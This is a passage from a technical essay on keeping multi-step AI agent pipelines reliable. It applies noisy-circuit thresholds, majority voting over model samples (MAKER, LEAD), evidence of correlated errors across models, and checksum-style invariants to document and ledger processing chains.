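A converse has to rule out every possible arrangement of gates, and the data-processing inequality makes that possible. Suppose we put one bit into a network whose gates have *k* inputs each, and look at a single output *L* layers later. At most *k*ᴸ paths lead from the output back to the original bit. Each gate on a path adds a flip with probability *e*, and a flip of this kind lets through at most a fraction (1 − 2*e*)² of the information, the contraction coefficient of the binary symmetric channel. The output therefore contains at most

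[*k*(1 − 2*e*)²]ᴸ

bits about the original. If the quantity in brackets is below 1, this shrinks toward zero as layers are added. A signal can survive without limit only if

*k*(1 − 2*e*)² > 1.

Each step has to gather information from enough separate places to replace what noise destroys. Pippenger's 1988 proof had the weaker factor 1 − 2*e* for each gate. *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (Evans and Schulman, 1999) improved this to (1 − 2*e*)² with a tight bound on how fast a signal loses information as it crosses noisy channels.

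In a plain chain, each "paid" mark is a copy of one earlier mark, so *k* is 1 and the condition fails for any error rate above zero. Better agents can delay the loss of the bit but can't prevent it unless they make no errors. With two inputs per step, the condition holds for error rates up to 14.6%, and with three, up to 21.1%.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a design exists. Mathematicians know the exact threshold only for formulas, networks in which each gate's output goes to just one other gate. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) proves that, for gates with an odd number of inputs, this threshold equals the error rate at which a majority gate stops improving on its inputs.

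| Inputs per gate | Highest error rate allowed by *k*(1 − 2*e*)² > 1 | Exact threshold for formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 21.1% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 23.3% |
| 7 | 31.1% | 27.1% |

Hajek and Weller showed in 1991 that the noise threshold for three-input gates is 1/6. The two-input case took longer because two inputs can tie. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, found that the threshold for NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1, is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other set of two-input gates has a higher threshold.

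Below the threshold, formulas can reliably compute every function of bits if all gates fail independently with the same fixed probability. At or above it, they cannot, even if some gates are worse than others and the original inputs are perfect. "Reliably" here means only that the chance of a wrong answer stays below some fixed level under 50%, however complicated the function.

Agents are more like circuits, because several agents can read the same file, just as several gates in a circuit can use the same earlier result. A formula is a special kind of circuit, so circuits can achieve anything that formulas can. But the impossibility proofs at 8.9% and 16.7% don't automatically apply to circuits. Unger conjectured that the two-input threshold also holds for circuits, where the proven limit was 14.6%, from Evans and Schulman's condition.

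### How many copies a chain would need

Suppose five agents maintain the "paid" mark side by side. At each step, every agent reads all five previous copies, takes the majority and writes one new copy, which is wrong 1% of the time. The error rates are the same as for a line of relays with five copies. The majority is wrong 0.1% of the time after 100 steps and 8.9% of the time after 10,000.

Here *k* is 5 and the error rate is far below the threshold, yet the mark still disappears in a long enough chain. Sooner or later, three of the five agents make an error at the same step, and all the agents after them copy the wrong majority. Below the threshold, reliability is possible if the number of copies grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. As in von Neumann's bundles, each agent needs to read only three of the copies.

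If the theory's assumptions held, protecting a long chain would therefore take surprisingly few extra copies. Lengthening the chain from 100 steps to 10,000 would raise the number needed from perhaps five to seven or nine. But the copies have to pass through separate steps. If a single agent reads a file with five copies of the mark and writes five new ones, it may misunderstand the instruction and spoil all five, in which case the chain behaves as though *k* were 1.

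### Codes that don't survive the computation

Seven copies still add more redundancy than the codes engineers use for transmission. A Hamming code, for example, can protect 57 bits against any single error by adding six more, for a total of 63, while storing three copies of each bit would take 171. A natural approach would be to encode the ledger once with such a code and let the agents work on the encoded version.

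Rachlin and Savage explain in *A Framework for Coded Computation* that this is difficult because a code's check bits have to remain correct after the computation. For example, a single check bit might be 1 when a message has an odd number of 1s, so the messages 11 and 10 have check bits 0 and 1. Combining the messages with exclusive or, which gives 1 where two bits differ, produces 01. Combining the check bits the same way produces 1, which is correct for 01. Combining the messages with AND, which gives 1 only where both bits are 1, produces 10. Its check bit should be 1, but combining the check bits with AND produces 0.

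Early work by Elias in 1958 and by Peterson and Rabin in 1959 already suggested that codes gain little over repetition for general logical operations. Winograd gave a sharp version in 1962. Suppose a code represents *k* bits with *n*, and any two of its codewords differ in at least *d* places. (Here *k* is the length of the message, not the number of inputs to a gate.) If applying AND to two codewords, position by position, always yields a codeword of the same code, then

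*n* ≥ *kd*.

Repeating each bit *d* times also takes *kd* bits, so no such code can use fewer bits than repetition. Correcting one error requires *d* to be 3, so the 57 bits need at least 171. The limit does not apply to operations based on exclusive or, much as column totals still match after an agent adds two ledgers entry by entry.

The theorem assumes that the result stays in the original code. In 1996, Daniel Spielman got around this limit by letting each operation produce a codeword of a weaker code and then converting it back to the stronger one, with noise present throughout. The conversion has to work on pieces of the encoded data, because decoding everything at once would leave the data unprotected, and one mistake could then corrupt all of it. According to Rachlin and Savage, the overhead of Spielman's method is quite large. They propose reducing it, and also consider machines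 in which a few larger, highly reliable gates do the decoding and encoding while smaller, noisy ones do most of the computing.

This last arrangement is probably the closest match to a sensible agent chain, with ordinary software as the reliable gates. Without those gates, an agent that reads a protected file, works out the new content and then writes new checks leaves the content unprotected in between. If the agent writes $1,520 instead of $1,250 and then recalculates the total from its own figures, the total will agree with the wrong entry.

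Storage is easier to protect than computation. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) builds on a proof that a memory made entirely of unreliable parts can still store information reliably. The memory has to keep repairing itself because stored information decays and "must be actively maintained" (Gács, 1986). In agent chains, disks and file systems already provide most of this protection by correcting their own errors, and the loss occurs when the content passes through a model.

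### Which assumptions does an agent step meet?

Current models may be accurate enough for some kinds of work. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 1.6% of the content per step in its first round trip in DELEGATE-52. That is well below the thresholds of 8.9% and 16.7%, but above the 0.73% and 1.07% that von Neumann's designs could tolerate. The comparison is rough because losing a percentage point of content is not the same as flipping a bit.

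What can be guaranteed also depends on what counts as a step. In SlopCodeBench, the best model passed all the new tests at only 28% of stages, so an agent that writes a whole feature is far too unreliable to serve as a gate. Smaller steps have lower error rates, which allowed models in a 2025 experiment to complete more than a million steps without an error by voting on each one.

Independence is much harder to satisfy. Pippenger's 1986 version is somewhat weaker than strict independence, requiring only that each gate work with at least a certain probability whatever the other gates have done. But agents can violate even this version. If two copies of an agent have misread "OS" as "operating system", the third will probably do the same.

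The guarantee fails if even a small share of errors affect every copy at once. Suppose each agent errs 1% of the time, and a tenth of those errors affect every copy. The majority then flips with a probability of at least 0.1% per step, no matter how many copies there are. After 100 steps it is wrong about 9% of the time, and after 1,000 steps about 43%. Below the threshold, extra copies can remove almost all independent errors, so shared errors determine the result in a long chain.

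Errors within one file are not independent either, as the critical failures in DELEGATE-52 showed. One bad edit can destroy every copy of an entry in the same file, so spare copies there give less protection than the formulas predict.

The theorems also assume a small, fixed alphabet, usually 0 and 1. Von Neumann left open the possibility of larger alphabets, and *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) studies them. A larger alphabet can make voting easier, since two agents that get an amount wrong will often write different amounts. But it makes voting on whole documents harder, because two good summaries of a meeting will almost never match word for word, so a majority gate would have no majority to output. The theory fits a ledger's categories and payment marks fairly well, but not free text.

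Finally, a gate has a table that gives the correct output for every input. Converting dollars to euros at a stated rate effectively has one too, so five agents can do the conversion separately and compare answers. Expanding a one-sentence request into a specification has no such table, so a vote among five planners can't show which specification the customer meant.

A restoring step also has to return each signal to its own original value. Von Neumann noted that restoring every signal to a single level destroys information, because a system with only one stable state cannot remember anything. A reviewing agent that changed every unusual category to "office supplies" would destroy information this way, even though the ledger would look more consistent after each review.

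## Does voting among model outputs work like a repetition code?

With language models, the copies in a repetition code are separate attempts at the same step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that ran for more than a million steps without a mistake. Its system, MAKER, used voting to choose every move in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that had to write out a whole solution at once usually managed five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, and failed almost completely beyond that.

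In MAKER, each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software discarded replies that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, counted the rest as votes, and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The team estimated that the expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made an error.

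One successful run is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. The votes are better evidence. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the third round of voting, as expected if errors are mostly independent.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose that each vote is right with probability *p* and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer is *k* votes ahead. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead has a mirror image, in which every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote becomes right. The original sequence has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it gives the odds that the right answer wins. The probability that it wins is

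1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

The chance that all *n* steps in a chain succeed is this probability raised to the power *n*. The table shows the results for the 20-disk puzzle if each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Average votes per step | All-steps success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 2.04 | practically 0% |
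| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 3.06 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.08 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the risk per step by about 99, so a chain 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. To finish *n* steps with probability *t*, the lead has to be at least about

ln(*n* / ln(1/*t*)) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of *n*. Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to *n* log *n*. For a 90% chance of solving the puzzle, votes that are right 99% of the time need a lead of four, while votes that are right 90% of the time need a lead of eight and about ten votes per step. About one in 1,000 of MAKER's shorter replies was wrong. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with a lead of three.

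This rule works better than a plain repetition code, which fixes the number of copies in advance. If votes are 99% accurate, taking a majority of seven at every step would solve the puzzle only 70% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises that to 99% and uses about four votes per step instead of seven, because the extra votes go to the steps where the votes disagree. Software counts the votes, so the counting adds no errors, whereas von Neumann's majority gates can make errors themselves.

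Small steps also matter. If a call had to produce *m* moves at once, a vote would count only if all *m* moves were right or, in the worst case that the team analyzed, all but one. For a given *k*, this multiplies the cost by 1/*p*ᵐ⁻¹. At 99% accuracy, using calls of 100 moves would cost almost three times as much as using single-move calls, and using calls of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much.

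### What the puzzle supplied

The Towers of Hanoi has several features that help voting. The prompt gave the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The complete state of the task is a list of 20 numbers, so each call could include everything relevant. Every step also has exactly one right answer, and software can check whether two replies match. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which would include finding the strategy.

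They anticipate two objections. One is that a short program can solve the puzzle, so nobody needs a model for it. They reply that they wanted to test reliability over a very long chain, not to get the solution. The other is that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors. They reply that some safety-critical tasks don't, and that a standard of zero errors exposes rare failures that researchers would otherwise overlook.

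The first reply is reasonable, but the objection still limits what the result implies for office work. When each step has exact rules and a single right answer, voting is effective, but it is also easy to write a program instead. Voting is most useful for steps that have one right answer but require some understanding of language, such as assigning an invoice to one of eight categories.

The team also tested a version in which agents had to break up the problem themselves. Some agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every multiplication of two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This result is preliminary, and multiplication still has exact answers.

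Besides voting, MAKER discarded overly long replies, because the error rate jumped to around 10% once a reply passed about 700 tokens, often because the model was confused and going in circles. It also rejected any position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. In coding terms, a discarded reply is an erasure, so these rules turned some silent errors into erasures. They made little difference to the average error rate, but they reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which was higher than independent errors would explain.

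Step 10,241 needed 18 votes. In sampled wrong answers, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto disk 2, which is illegal. These answers agreed on the move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the software counted them as separate candidates. If they had also agreed on the position, their votes would have counted together against the right answer.

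Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, whose theory covers erasures, cite MAKER as an independent example of the small, cross-checked steps they recommend. They call the match structural, since their theory assumes deterministic checks and MAKER relies on random samples.

### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Errors on a slightly harder puzzle were much less independent. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested one-step calls with the same kind of voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a single row have to change places by sliding and jumping. As in MAKER, the prompt explained the strategy. The table shows the share of runs that GPT-5.2 completed without an error at low reasoning effort.

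| Checkers per color | Moves | One call per step | Voting with a lead of three | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting fixed nearly all errors with 14 or 16 checkers per color but none with 15 or 17. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time and tended to give the same wrong answer. If every step had carried the same risk, success would have fallen steadily with length. On the few hard steps, requiring a larger lead makes a right decision less likely. If a vote is right 40% of the time and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three lowers the chance of a right decision to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%.

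When the first votes disagree, LEAD, the method that Pushkin and Abbé propose, has the model write out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. Software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and counts each remaining sequence's move for the current step as a vote. GPT-5.2 could sometimes get a hard step right in the middle of a sequence even when it got that step wrong at the start of one. With 17 checkers per color, the first 17 votes were often unanimous for a wrong answer, so the researchers drew 70 instead. LEAD then used about 21 times as many tokens as plain voting.

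Pushkin and Abbé did not include MAKER's rules for discarding replies, and they consider it unclear whether those rules would catch errors that a model makes confidently. Their examples suggest that a simple check would have caught many of them. On the hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave a red checker out of a long row of identical ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Either mistake gives the board the wrong length, so a format check like MAKER's, which required every disk to be present, would have rejected those replies however many votes they had.

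### A ceiling that more votes can't raise

Suppose that on a fraction *c* of steps, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Voting fails on all of them. If such steps occur independently and voting succeeds everywhere else, all-steps success is

(1 − *c*)ⁿ.

With *c* at 0.1%, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 37% of the time, however many votes each step gets. To finish a million steps with 90% probability, *c* must be at most about one in ten million.

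If most but not all of the samples give the wrong answer, extra votes lower the success rate toward the same figure. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on the hard steps and always right on the others. With one vote per step, it completes 55% of the 1,000-step chains. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces this to 46%, and the share approaches 37% as the required lead grows.

These figures are averages over many chains. A particular chain either contains a hard step or doesn't, so with enough votes it will succeed almost every time or almost never. That is roughly what happened in Checkers Jumping, where the results with 14, 15 and 16 checkers per color were 100%, 0% and 96%.

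The ceiling applies to repeated votes on the same question, but not to every design. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that errors from one wording don't affect every sample. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had largely different hard steps, which suggests that mixing models could help, though they did not test this. Rare hard steps are also easy to miss beforehand. When Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it got no step wrong both times.

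### Do separate authors make separate mistakes?

Engineers tried to get independent errors from human programmers long before they tried to get them from models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programs developed independently also fail independently.

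The assumption that versions fail independently did not hold in an experiment with 27 versions of a program prepared at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that inputs that made more than one version fail were far more common than independence would predict. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

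According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have again begun generating many versions of a program, now that models have made it cheap. But 27 versions from one model are probably less independent than 27 from different people.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public collections of test results and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. More accurate models also had more correlated errors. Replacing weak models with stronger ones may therefore reduce mistakes, but voting will correct a smaller share of the mistakes the stronger models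 still make.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 questions with ten options each and found 160 that all 37 models answered incorrectly. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one on a typical question. The actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%. No vote among those models could have produced the right answer to any of the 160 questions, although the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

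The same problem appears with newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If 15 models this accurate made errors independently, their majority vote would almost never be wrong.

At least one of the 15 voters was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the group collectively knows the answers, as the paper concludes it does. If each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. A right answer helps only if someone can identify it, and a vote can't do that when most voters make the same mistake.

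### Agent techniques as communication methods

Voting is one of several techniques that Omidvar and Akhlaghi describe in terms of communication engineering. They tested most of them on 300 hard tasks in algebra, school mathematics and programming, using two open models of 24 and 30 billion parameters and a third model as judge. A single call averaged 0.694 out of 1. The table shows how much each technique improved on that score and the resources it used.

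| Communication method | Agent technique | Quality gain | Cost, relative to one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection combining | Ask two models and keep the better answer | 14.2% | 2.1 |
| Equal-weight combining | Ask two models and merge their answers | 15.5% | 4.0 |
| Repetition with a vote | Take five samples and choose the most common answer | 16.8% | 6.6 |
| Retransmission | Retry up to five times and merge the attempts | 11.2% | 4.0 |
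| Retransmission with new check data | Retry with a critic's corrections | 14.7% | 6.2 |
| Turbo decoding | Let a generator and a critic take turns | 13.0% | 5.6 |
| Fountain code | Keep sampling until confident | 18.8% | 6.2 |
| Forward error correction | Ask for a separate reasoning section with the answer | 4.4% | 3.4 |
| Adaptive coding | Choose a technique for each task | 26% | 6.2 |

The last row shows a router that looks up the 20 most similar past tasks and picks a technique that worked well on them. With a heavier penalty on cost, it matched the best fixed technique for less than half the cost. Asking two models and keeping the better answer gave most of the benefit of the five-sample vote at about a third of the cost.

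The analogy also helps explain why weighting votes doesn't always help. A radio receiver with several antennas gives more weight to the clearer signals, which works only if it can measure how clear they are. Omidvar and Akhlaghi found the same when merging answers. When the judge's scores were reliable, weighting answers by quality produced a gain of 7.9%, compared with 6.2% for equal weighting. With a pair of 14-billion-parameter models and a noisier judge, weighting by quality gained only 6.2%, compared with 11.6% for equal weighting. Repeated criticism likewise needs a capable generator. With a pair of models of three to four billion parameters, the average quality of the answers sent back for revision fell from 0.619 to 0.514 after the first round, and only a rule that kept the best version so far prevented a loss.

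For one of these techniques, they measured how much independent information a second model adds. If *d* models' scores have an average correlation of *r*, their effective number is

*d* / (1 + (*d* − 1)*r*).

Two models were equivalent to between 1.14 and 1.71 independent models across the test configurations. On the 300 hard tasks, they were equivalent to 1.20, with a correlation of 0.67. If that correlation stayed the same as models were added, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.5 independent models. The correlation varied widely between kinds of task and was about zero on algebra and 0.73 on programming. These are correlations between the judge's quality scores, so they don't show whether the models made the same mistake or different mistakes on the same difficult task.

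The quality gains should also be read with some caution because, in several of the techniques, the judge that scored the final answers also chose or criticized answers. Omidvar and Akhlaghi acknowledge this and report that in another test, methods without a judge gave the best result on 39% of tasks. More fundamentally, their mapping provides useful designs but not Shannon's guarantees. They did not calculate a capacity for any model, and they tested single tasks, not chains in which each answer becomes the next input.

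### When does adding voters help?

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of voting that includes shared errors. Many agents answer a yes-or-no question and send their answers to a layer of nodes. Each node takes the majority vote of a small group and sends the result to the next layer, and so on up a tree. Each message flips with probability *e*. Within a group, all the votes are identical with probability ρ and independent otherwise.

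They measure accuracy by its distance from a coin toss. When that distance is small, each layer multiplies it by

α = (1 − 2*e*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)*s*],

where *s* is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. If α is 1 or less, the result approaches a coin toss as layers are added, even though every node takes a majority. If α is above 1, accuracy grows until it levels off.

With groups of three and no shared votes, α exceeds 1 when fewer than one message in six flips, the same threshold as for a three-input majority gate. The limit falls to 10% when the votes are identical half the time, and to 4.5% when they are identical 80% of the time. Shared votes also raise the final error rate. If 1% of messages flip, a tall tree settles at about 0.03% wrong answers with independent votes, compared with 1.1% when the votes are identical half the time.

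A tree can improve accuracy and still waste money, because the same budget could pay for more reasoning by a single agent. For weak agents in groups of three, with perfect messages and independent votes, doubling the number of agents multiplies the gap between accuracy and 50% by about 1.29. If the votes are identical half the time, the factor is only 1.15. A single agent is the better investment if doubling its budget multiplies the gap by more than the tree does.

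The theory is probably too optimistic about shared errors because it assumes that whether one group's votes are identical doesn't depend on the other groups. Under that assumption, correct answers from other groups can outvote one group's mistake. But if a question misleads most of the agents at the bottom of the tree, every layer strengthens the wrong answer, since voting reinforces whichever answer most agents give. Liu and colleagues tested the theory with simulations built on its own assumptions, not with language models.

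### Voting on text

All of these results depend on matching answers, and whole documents rarely match. Suppose an agent gets each entry in the 100-entry ledger right 99% of the time, independently. It produces a perfect ledger in 37% of attempts, and two attempts are both perfect only 13% of the time. In a vote on whole ledgers, often no two would match, so the vote has to be on individual entries.

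Voting on individual entries requires matching them up across drafts. Suppose three drafts list the same day's payments for rent, phone and ink, and each puts a different one first. All three are correct, but a line-by-line vote has no majority for the first line. Numbering the entries would solve this in a ledger, but free text may have no corresponding parts to number.

Omidvar and Akhlaghi tested two ways around the problem. In one, a model groups answers that have the same meaning, and the group with the highest total quality score wins. In the other, a model merges the answers into a new one. Grouping worked better with models of seven to eight billion parameters, scoring 0.793 against 0.766 for merging. With the smallest models, merging worked better on factual questions because the model was too weak to group answers consistently. Both methods depend on a model that can make mistakes,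 whereas MAKER counted votes with software.

Merging may also leave errors uncorrected. To check that the merging model added no knowledge of its own, Omidvar and Akhlaghi gave it one text with a doubtful claim about the speed of light and another with the wrong year for special relativity. The merged answer repeated both, which they counted as a pass. But each claim appeared in only one of the texts, so there was no correct copy to outvote it.

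N-version programming avoids the matching problem by comparing programs' outputs instead of their code. Two programs can share almost no code and still return the same output for every input, and software can compare outputs exactly. Comparing outputs doesn't merge the programs into one, so the company has to keep running several versions or choose one.

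## Can redundancy inside the artifact act as an error-correcting code?

Voting requires running the same step several times. A few check values, such as the total at the foot of the ledger, take much less computation. If the ledger carried them from step to step, it might be enough to run each step once and have a program check for damage afterward.

### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

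The simplest check value is a parity bit, which here makes the number of 1s in a block even. If one bit flips, the receiver knows that the block is damaged but not where. If one bit is erased instead, the receiver can fill it in, since only one value makes the number even. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the receiver doesn't notice the damage.

Before the first step, a program could record the number of entries in the ledger, the total of the amounts and a hash of each row. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if any character in the row does. The table shows what each check would reveal after a step that should not have changed the entries.

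| Damage | Entry count | Total | Row hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry missing | Detected | Detected | Located |
| $1,520 instead of $1,250 | Missed | Detected | Located |
| One amount $270 too high, another $270 too low | Missed | Missed | Located |
| Wrong payee | Missed | Missed | Located |

None of these checks can restore a lost entry. The shortfall in the total gives the missing amount, but the date and payee have to come from a saved copy of the original, because nobody can work them out from a hash. A program with that copy could also compare the rows directly, so the hashes are mainly useful when the original is stored elsewhere or is too large to reread at every step.

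With more totals, a program can correct an amount without a saved copy. Suppose the accountant arranges the 100 amounts in ten rows and ten columns, and records a total for each row, each column and the whole grid. The $1,520 makes one row and one column each add up to $270 more than their recorded totals. The error must be where they cross, so the program subtracts $270 from the amount there. This method takes 21 extra numbers, while keeping three copies of every amount takes 200 extra.

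If two errors in the same row cancel out, the row total still matches but two column totals don't, so the errors can be detected but their row can't be identified. Errors can go undetected only if at least four numbers are wrong. These could be four amounts at the corners of a rectangle, with errors that cancel within each row and column. They could also be one amount, its row total, its column total and the grand total, which all change when an agent miscopies an amount and then updates the totals to match.

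### Checks that survive arithmetic

The grid protects a ledger that should stay the same. When an agent correctly converts the ledger to euros, every amount changes and the old row hashes no longer match. The hash of a row containing $10.03 can't be used to predict the hash of the same row containing €8.53. To be useful after a step that transforms the data, a check value has to change predictably with the data.

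Totals do this for some kinds of arithmetic. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, used them to protect matrix calculations on computers with many processors, any one of which might fail. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and to multiply two matrices one combines each row of the first with each column of the second. For example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
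|---|---|---|
| First matrix, row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First matrix, row 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Second matrix, row 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Second matrix, row 2 | 7 | 8 |

The top left number of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the whole product has the rows 19, 22 and 43, 50. Before multiplying, Huang and Abraham add a row of column totals to the first matrix (4, 6) and a column of row totals to the second (11, 15). Multiplying the enlarged matrices by the usual rules gives this result:

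| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column total | 62 | 72 | 134 |

The multiplication itself produces the correct row and column totals for the result matrix, without anyone adding up its entries. If a faulty processor produces 34 instead of 43, the entries in the second row and the first column each add up to 9 less than their totals, and adding 9 to the entry where they cross restores the right number. The method works because multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the products, so the check values can go through the same calculation as the data. Huang and Abraham proved that the totals also stay correct under addition, multiplication by a constant, swapping rows with columns, and one way of factoring a matrix.

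For large matrices, the extra hardware is a small fraction of the original, whereas running three copies and voting triples it. The method is less general than voting, which can protect any calculation. The work must also be divided so that one faulty processor damages only a limited part of the result and can't mask its own error when the program checks the totals. An agent that edits a ledger and then checks it doesn't meet this second condition, because the same fault can affect both the edit and the check.

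Rounding weakens the checks even in pure arithmetic. In the euro ledger, the new total should be 0.85 times the old one, but the agent rounds each of the 100 amounts by up to half a cent. The new total will typically be off by about three cents and could be off by as much as 50. If the program tolerates a difference of ten cents, it will rarely raise a false alarm, but it will miss smaller errors.

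Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured this trade-off for the low-precision numbers that AI hardware commonly uses. The standard formula for the tolerance fails at that precision, so Khosla ran 20,000 multiplications without faults and set the tolerance to give about one false alarm per million. When Khosla then flipped bits in finished results, the check caught 76% of single flips in the bits that set a number's scale, short of the 90% target fixed in advance. It caught none of 600 samples with flips in the least significant bits, which typically changed a number by between 0.4% and 3%.

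Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, found that ordinary totals could not cover attention, the operation a language model uses to relate different parts of its input. One step in attention turns scores into proportions, which does not preserve the totals. They designed a single check for the whole operation that added 5.3% to the chip area. Such checks protect the arithmetic inside a model from faulty hardware, but they would not stop a model on perfect hardware from writing $1,520.

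### What stays the same in a rewrite?

Each step in a document chain likewise needs its own invariant, meaning something that a correct result must share with the input. Some steps have good ones:

| Step | What a program can compare | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Split the ledger by category | Every row hash appears exactly once, in the right file | Practically nothing |
| Convert dollars to euros | Dates and payees are the same, and the new total is about 0.85 times the old | Errors in the amounts that cancel out |
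| Assign a category to each expense | Dates, payees and amounts are the same | Whether the categories are right |
| Write a one-page summary | Any figures in the summary also appear in the ledger | Whether it covers what matters and describes it fairly |

The protection gets weaker as the step requires more judgment. A program could check the conversion completely by multiplying every amount by 0.85, but that would repeat the whole conversion and make the agent unnecessary. Checking a matrix multiplication takes far less work than doing it. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the multiplication takes about a billion operations and the check takes a few million.

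A program has almost nothing to compare between a prose summary and its source, because the summary should differ in length and leave out most of the details. Word counts or paragraph hashes would only show that the agent changed the text.

Writers can, however, add redundancy to the parts of a text that depend on data. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had agents attach a recipe to every number in a research paper. Each recipe is a few lines of code that calculate the number from the raw data. After each edit, a program reruns the recipe and checks that the result rounds to the number in the text. The recipe has to read data files that the agent has not altered, and it can't simply contain the answer. When the recipes ran automatically, the agents corrected every error planted in the papers.

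Nguyen and Bagci also explain why a program can't reliably check a number in the text just by searching for it anywhere in the data. A real project contains thousands of values, and a wrong number is usually close to one of them. In coding terms, the valid values are so close together that an error tends to turn one into another. A recipe avoids this by specifying which value the sentence should contain.

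The recipe can still be wrong. It might count 14 data series where the sentence means 12 distinct ones, and the number would pass the check. Each recipe has a short description so that a co-author or another model can compare it with the sentence, but that comparison again requires judgment.

### A tidy format is not redundancy

Agents often exchange information in a structured format such as JSON, which labels each value with a name. Developers sometimes treat such formats as protection against drift. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested whether they provide it, using short briefs that each contained 12 made-up facts, such as a task's owner, deadline and budget. Each agent read the previous agent's message and wrote out the whole brief again, for six hops.

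Zeng compared five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every name and number exactly, JSON with six fixed headings, lists of subject, relation and object, and plain lines of names and values. With a strong model (DeepSeek-v4-flash), at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format. Prose with the instruction to keep names and numbers kept all the facts and used about a quarter fewer tokens than JSON.

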